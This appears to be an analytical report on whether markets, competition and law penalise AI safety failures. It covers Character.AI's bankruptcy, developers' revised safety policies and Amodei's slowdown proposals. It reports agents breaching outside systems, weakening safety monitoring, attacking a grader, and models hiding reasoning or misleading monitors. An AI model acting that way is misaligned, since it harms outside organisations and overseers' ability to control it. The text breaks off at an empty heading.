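Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the winning bid for its app, brand and AI models at just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court will consider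 both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Character.AI lost part of its value before the first lawsuit, so unsafe products don't explain all of its fall from $1 billion to $32 million. Investors in 2023 were paying for two well-known researchers and a company that built its own models. After these founders left, Character.AI stopped developing models and relied on open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

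Users didn't abandon the app when the first death became public. It had grown to 20 million monthly users by February 2025, four months after Garcia sued. When the company went bankrupt, its chief executive, Colin Adams, put the number at about 12 million in a sworn declaration to the court. Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the declaration leaves unclear when the company took this count.

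The date of the count matters because Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company said it was responding at least partly to regulators, according to Fortune (2025). It had also started showing ads a few months earlier. If the two figures are comparable, the drop could reflect lost teenagers, annoyed adults or worried parents. State attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million users in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

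Character.AI's revenue rose throughout, and the company had its best month two months before it went bankrupt. Monthly subscription income grew from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, when advertising brought in another $2.5 million. Based on the user counts above, the company was then earning about 44 cents per user a month, up from roughly 13 cents in 2025.

Character.AI's costs were the larger problem. In the first eight months of 2026, they included $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for pay, according to Adams's declaration as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The table shows these as monthly averages.

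| Item, 2026 | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue in August | 5.3 |
| Computing, January–August average | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August average | 2.5 |
| Operating loss in August | 8 to 9 |

Computing and pay came to $9.5 million, $4.2 million more than the company earned in its best month. The reported loss implies another $4 million to $5 million of other expenses, including lawyers and marketing. Even if all of those other expenses had resulted from the safety failures, Character.AI would still have lost about $4 million a month without them. The company had also been spending $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, before most of the legal trouble. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

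Many AI companies keep operating at a loss because investors cover the difference. Character.AI raised $150 million in 2023, which would have lasted about a year and a half at a loss of $8.5 million a month. According to Rijo's summary of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, and the safety failures probably did most of their damage this way. They may have determined when the company failed, and perhaps whether it got another chance to become profitable. But investors had other reasons to stay away. Many employees left because they doubted that the company had a long-term future, and an investor reading the same accounts could easily have agreed.

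The penalty also came late and missed some of the people responsible for the early product. Google had made its $2.7 billion deal before Garcia's lawsuit, and Shazeer now works at OpenAI. A founder studying this history might conclude that releasing quickly paid very well. Kentucky's lawsuit against the founders personally could change that conclusion if it succeeds.

Regulators had more visible influence on the product than customers did. The state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy, and the announced sale excludes accounts belonging to users under 18.

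### OpenAI's incidents and lawsuits

OpenAI has faced similar accusations and kept growing. Adam Raine's family blames ChatGPT for his suicide at 16, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame (Fortune, 2026). On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had sued it in June. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

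A lawsuit that drives out a small company may barely affect how a large one behaves. If defending such cases cost $2 million a month, the bill would take 38 percent of Character.AI's revenue in its best month and 0.06 percent of OpenAI's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Damages could be far larger than legal fees, but OpenAI can also raise far more money than Character.AI ever could.

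By mid-October OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The magazine Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A few weeks later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

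OpenAI's revenue grew by about 49 percent in the third quarter, even though news of the Medicare breach came out that September. If safety is profitable, business customers should have reacted to the breach, since a company that gives an agent access to its systems needs the agent to stay within bounds. The quarter's revenue may not reflect their reaction, however, because OpenAI had released strong models and cut prices in July, and most of the quarter had passed before the news came out.

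The autumn figures fit the prediction better. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion in the same month. The state lawsuits and several of the disclosures came in this period and may have put off some customers. But the lead in growth had already switched between the two companies once that year, after a change in products and prices, and another such change could explain the autumn figures equally well.

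Weekly cancellation figures would help separate the explanations, because a scandal should cause a sudden jump in cancellations and a better rival product should cause a more gradual rise. Customers may also have expected the incidents to have little effect on them. The Medicare breach harmed the Australian government and potentially its patients, who had no OpenAI accounts to cancel.

### Grok's sexualised images

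In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people, including some children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

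With the first of these changes, xAI began charging for the feature instead of removing it, which suggests that it saw demand. Its later restrictions followed the threats from regulators. Most of the people in the photographs were not the customers, and the users who asked for the images were getting what they wanted, so any loss of sales would have had to come from other users or advertisers who objected.

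Investors didn't visibly object. On 6 January, while the images were still spreading, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably committed before the scandal broke, so the timing is weak evidence that it didn't deter them. Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, so the price SpaceX paid for xAI in February doesn't show how an outsider would have judged the damage.

The temporary bans must have reduced Grok's use in the countries that imposed them. Any wider effect is hard to find, partly because Grok already had a small share of the business market and is bundled with a social network that people use for other reasons.

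### Anthropic's test intrusions

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

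An alignment-first developer should have more to lose from such an admission than its rivals, because it markets itself partly on caution. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply that quarter, from 144 to 47 percent, but observers mostly blamed its products and OpenAI's new models. In November, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had planned to ask. If the disclosure hurt Anthropic's business, the effect is too small to identify.

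Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. A customer who wanted a frontier developer with a clean record would have had few options. When several rivals fail in the same way, the failures give customers no reason to switch, so comparing one firm with another won't reveal any loss of trust in the industry as a whole.

The market's weak reaction may be fortunate. Suppose two developers each have ten such incidents a year. One looks hard, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds three and publishes one. A customer who counted published incidents would think the first developer eight times as dangerous. If customers acted on those counts, competition would favour developers that don't look for incidents or don't disclose them. At present, outsiders mostly can't distinguish a firm with many failures from one that reports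 them honestly, and punishing failures in the market can only improve safety if they can.

### Which failures cost firms money

| Case | Who bore the harm or cost | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | The Pentagon, which lost uses it wanted | Loss of a $200 million contract and a federal ban; total revenue more than doubled the next quarter | Demand for Claude's coding tool |
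| Deaths of young Character.AI users | Users and their families | Usage grew at first and revenue kept rising; bankruptcy two years after the first suit | Computing costs; founders' departure |
| OpenAI's agent incidents and the state lawsuits | Outsiders; users, including children | Revenue up about 49 percent in the third quarter, then little growth in the autumn | New models and price changes at both leading firms |
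| Grok's sexualised images | People in the photographs | Temporary national bans; $20 billion of new funding announced during the scandal | Investors probably committed earlier |
| Claude's intrusions during tests | Outside organisations | Slower growth, then a share sale above the planned price range | OpenAI's recovery; similar failures at Meta and Google |

Market pressure has been quickest when users notice and dislike a fault. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users' complaints, and businesses readily move work to a model that does it better. Market pressure has also been severe for Character.AI, which was already losing money and needed new investors.

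The large developers have lost few sales over failures that mainly hurt outsiders. Governments responded to the Medicare breach and the Grok images, but most customers apparently kept paying, as one would expect given the hazard externality. None of these developers had to take its main product off the market for long, so no rival got the kind of opportunity that Boeing got when the Comet was grounded.

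Anthropic received the most deliberate financial penalty in the table for keeping a safety limit, and the customer that imposed it had the power to ban Anthropic from other work. Anthropic could afford the penalty because its commercial sales were growing so fast. The same decision would have cost much more for a developer that depended on government contracts or whose product was only as good as its rivals'.

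## How developers changed their own safety practices under competition

Anthropic lost one contract by refusing the Pentagon. Its safety policy could once have hurt its business far more, because it required the company to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has rewritten that policy several times since 2023, and its rivals have revised theirs. The revisions are useful evidence about which practices survive competition, since a firm can keep a promise indefinitely if it demands little, but has a reason to reconsider a more demanding one before having to act on it.

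### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was based on if-then commitments. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran the company's safety procedures.

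The table lists the main changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between full assessments instead of three; a general argument that a model is far from dangerous replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
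| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more unilateral commitment to pause; new public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower definition of automated AI research; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report |

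Some of the early changes were probably improvements. Anthropic had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to develop better tests. The May 2025 change looks more convenient, because Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, much more than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but when the same company writes, applies and amends the rule, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse.

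Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger protections are on the second list, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

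Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stopped development while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

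Anthropic gave up a burdensome pledge and cited its competitors, as a firm in a race to the bottom would be expected to do. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen, and it had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost. It acted on what it expected to happen, much as the firms in Choi and colleagues' model release early because each expects the other to.

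The change also damaged Anthropic's credibility. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the new version, recalls employees insisting more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless from any developer. This matters for competition because, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals slow down in response to a cautious firm only if they believe its commitment.

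### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary. It will also try to copy a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but it does not promise to delay to do so.

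Neither promise to delay applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless. For example, if five competitors have highly capable models and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The second promise would therefore usually not apply.

The promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which roughly means able to automate AI research. One test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. If progress would have fallen to half its past rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the past rate, then AI would have doubled the pace compared with having no AI tools. But the model would not pass the test under the July 2026 wording, because overall progress had not sped up.

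OpenAI had tied its own rules to its rivals' conduct a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model with a High ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and requires safeguards for a Critical ability during development too, whether or not the company plans a release. In April 2025 the company added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". In its explanation of the update, OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that the same update made OpenAI's testing for political disinformation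 voluntary.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described its measures as recommendations for the whole field and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's 2025 framework counted a danger only if Meta's model would uniquely make it possible, so a rival's earlier release could remove a danger from consideration. xAI's framework from the same year relied heavily on benchmark scores. Among other conditions for release, it required that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, a standard that would delay few products.

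| Developer | Condition involving rivals | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | It is clearly ahead, or all its rivals can show strong protection | Promises to delay if its own protection falls short |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May loosen its requirements, after announcing it |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | May not adopt its own |
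| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools already make the harm possible | Does not count the danger as its own |

The difference between Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's matters most when nobody knows how careful the other developers are, which is most of the time. OpenAI's requirements still apply then, because the company must establish that a rival has behaved badly before relaxing them. Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply, because it requires strong evidence that the company is ahead or that all its competitors are behaving well. Anthropic therefore now has a weaker written obligation to stop than OpenAI, despite its more cautious reputation.

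### Practices that spread

Anthropic's policy influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, before any law required them to. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so the classifiers that Anthropic built to meet ASL-3 provide stronger evidence of a race to the top. These programs check requests and answers for help with biological weapons. Some other companies have introduced similar ones, even though they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate researchers.

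Hiring may be one way safety practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because experienced AI researchers are scarce, and it would work even if no customer cared about safety. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he refers to the practice only as "X". He also concedes that being ahead gives a company the most influence on others but speeds up the whole field.

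Outside scrutiny has also spread, from only the products that companies sell to the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewers can also influence what a developer publishes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed.

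Anthropic's reports have become longer and cover more. The August report is 186 pages long and covers an internal-only model slightly more capable than Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a weak check if Claude is the system in doubt.

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some hacking capability in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the previous model's 33 percent. This method suits an open-weight model because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals, but has to supply knowledge that the model never learned.

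The sacrifice doesn't seem to have ruined the product. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of progress, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka noted. Most customers don't need a model that is good at hacking, so this was a comparatively small alignment tax. The case is still evidence against the idea that competition, or being Chinese and open-weight, rules out precautions that require sacrifices.

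### Delays in 2026

OpenAI took the most disruptive precautions after several accidents in one summer. During a security test, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was also developing Astra, which it suspected had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

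OpenAI also introduced monitoring in which simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring half of its models' work would add about 10 percent to the total, a considerable expense for a company losing billions of dollars a quarter.

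OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and judged its safeguards good enough for release. This was only 25 days after OpenAI first concluded that the model might be that dangerous. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

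These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, and it credits several long-running projects as well as the work done during the delay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has made a model safer or taught it to do well on safety tests.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed its newest model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. It also restricted employees' use of the model, which made the delay a bigger sacrifice than an ordinary postponed launch because Anthropic gave up some of the model's help with its research. Anthropic also planned to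 experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to help train its successors.

Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this pause. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, leaves such pauses to the company's judgment. A developer can therefore drop a binding pledge and later do some of what it had pledged, but rivals and customers can't count on it to do so again.

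Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares jumped on the announcement. The rise does not necessarily mean that investors approved of the caution, especially as the MSCI and encryption news also affected the price that week.

### Practices that eroded

OpenAI cut outside testing from months to days, even as companies were publishing more about their safety procedures. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared soon after reports of the reduced testing time. The new framework relied more on automated tests, which might let a company check a model thoroughly in less time but are least useful against dangers nobody has thought to test for.

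Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities, limits and test results. xAI published one about six weeks after releasing Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report can't help a customer decide whether to start using the product, and the delay suggests the company did not treat the report as a condition of release.

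OpenAI may have weakened the team responsible for its safety framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A month later, the company was rewriting the framework itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The revision could make the rules stricter or looser, though OpenAI has said it wants to extend its safeguards across all of training.

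Some employees have left in protest. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning of human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

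Two resignations are weak evidence about thousands of employees, but departures could gradually change how companies behave. If safety-minded staff move to the more careful developer, they strengthen the pressure that Amodei describes. If they leave the industry, as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged in October, the remaining staff at every frontier developer will on average be more comfortable with speed, and companies would become less cautious without any executive deciding that they should.

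By November the doubts extended well beyond the people who had resigned. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous and nobody surveyed the staff, so the "many" employees could be a minority.

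Both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did so would be relying on an untrusted system for its own research, even though the policy would look alignment-first from outside. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Whether the two kinds of developer still differ

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest outside look at whether a developer near the alignment-first end has the evidence it claims to need. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They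 gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

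These findings don't fit the alignment-first label well. Anthropic's models were probably safe to release because they weren't capable of doing enough harm, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. A fast-deployment developer could have relied on the same reason.

METR has not published an equivalent pair of reviews for OpenAI, so its criticisms of Anthropic don't show that Anthropic is worse than OpenAI. The best available comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic led OpenAI by only 0.38 points, or 16 percent of the gap between the best and worst of the nine companies, and OpenAI was ahead in risk assessment. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

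The index also found that developers converged in military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and they gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both entered the military market, though Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that it kept stricter limits there.

### Competition, law or learning

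Competition best explains the loss of the pledges to pause. These pledges were potentially the most expensive part of the frameworks, and Anthropic explicitly blamed the behaviour it expected from other developers. The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also let a rival's conduct affect how much protection a company provides or which dangers it counts. These companies have different investors and customers but made similar exceptions, which suggests a shared pressure.

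New laws explain more about what companies publish. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks or set out how they should do so. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework to show how its practices matched the Californian and European rules. Publication will probably continue even if customers and recruits lose interest, because the law now supports it. But these laws can't be the reason for the first frameworks, which came earlier, and neither OpenAI in August nor Anthropic in November attributed its delay to a legal duty.

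The delays look more like learning from accidents than a response to competition. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, just after a quarter in which Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, when competition alone should have made it speed up. Both companies added safeguards after their models broke into outside systems, which showed them that a model can do damage before its release. By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of each frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

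Learning doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Anthropic learned that its danger thresholds were hard to apply, and this contributed to its decision to drop the pledge to pause. The explanations can also overlap, since a company whose model breaks into a stranger's computers learns something about its models but also has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and nervous business customers.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and Anthropic's postponement was to last six. Neither delay was long enough to show whether a developer would keep waiting while losing customers to a rival. Johnson's account of Amodei's position suggests that Anthropic would not, since Amodei hoped its pause would encourage other developers to support a wider one and did not intend Anthropic to wait alone while they overtook it.

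## Slowdown proposals, voluntary agreements and law

Amodei had argued since September 2026 that the whole industry needed to slow down and that competition alone would not make it do so. If he is right, the industry's direction depends partly on what governments require and what rivals can lawfully agree to do.

### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and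 more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, thinks such a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so he expects an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

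His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

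Amodei and his co-founders had hoped to get AI companies to compete on safety, and he still describes the plan as a way to encourage a race to the top. But competition can spread only the first step. A company can take in evaluators at modest cost, tell recruits and customers about them, and wait for rivals to follow. The other two steps involve going slower, and they need an agreement or a law because a rival gains by not following.

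### Support and suspicion

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed the proposal within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, disagreed. Employees of frontier developers also published an open letter on pacing (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The employees' views could matter if developers compete for staff as Amodei describes.

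*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff, before the essay appeared, that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power that week that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run would have freed chips for paying customers, so slowing down may have cost OpenAI less than usual. In his public reply to Amodei, Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but added that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

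A developer gives up little by endorsing a slowdown before one begins. On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Hassabis had backed pacing eleven weeks earlier.

Critics suspected Amodei of trying to protect Anthropic's lead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* complained that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He does not think the industry should police itself.

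Some of Amodei's ideas fit the suspicion of self-interest better than others. A general freeze would preserve the leader's position. Export controls on chips, which he also supports, would hold back Chinese rivals. But a rule against using new models in research would hurt the leader most, since it has the best model. The suspicion is also hard to reconcile with complaints from the opposite side. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

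### The November sequel

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes much of the proposal, which has five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
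- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency could stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

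In the second part of *AI*, Parekh (2026) observes that the powers to block training amount to something like a licence to train, which he considers the most far-reaching idea in the essay. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was justified.

In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that developers use for research. He now prefers thresholds, because a developer can get past them by making its models safer. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap. Thresholds require someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over those judgments. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than safety, but a cap gives a developer no credit for good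 safety work. A cap would also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, as Parekh notes, so it would probably meet more resistance from the industry.

Anthropic has adopted some of the proposals on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Separately, it has paused general releases. Constantin reports that more than 100 staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently.

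The wait that Amodei wants from Congress is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic chose for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei considers even six weeks a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had already said, in a report discussed by techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, that it would pause for longer only if its frontier competitors verifiably paused too.

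OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. Written by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, it calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. The company also disclosed a pause in training its most capable models in September. But as Parekh points out, OpenAI proposed no waiting period and named nobody to enforce the limits.

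### How much time the measures would buy

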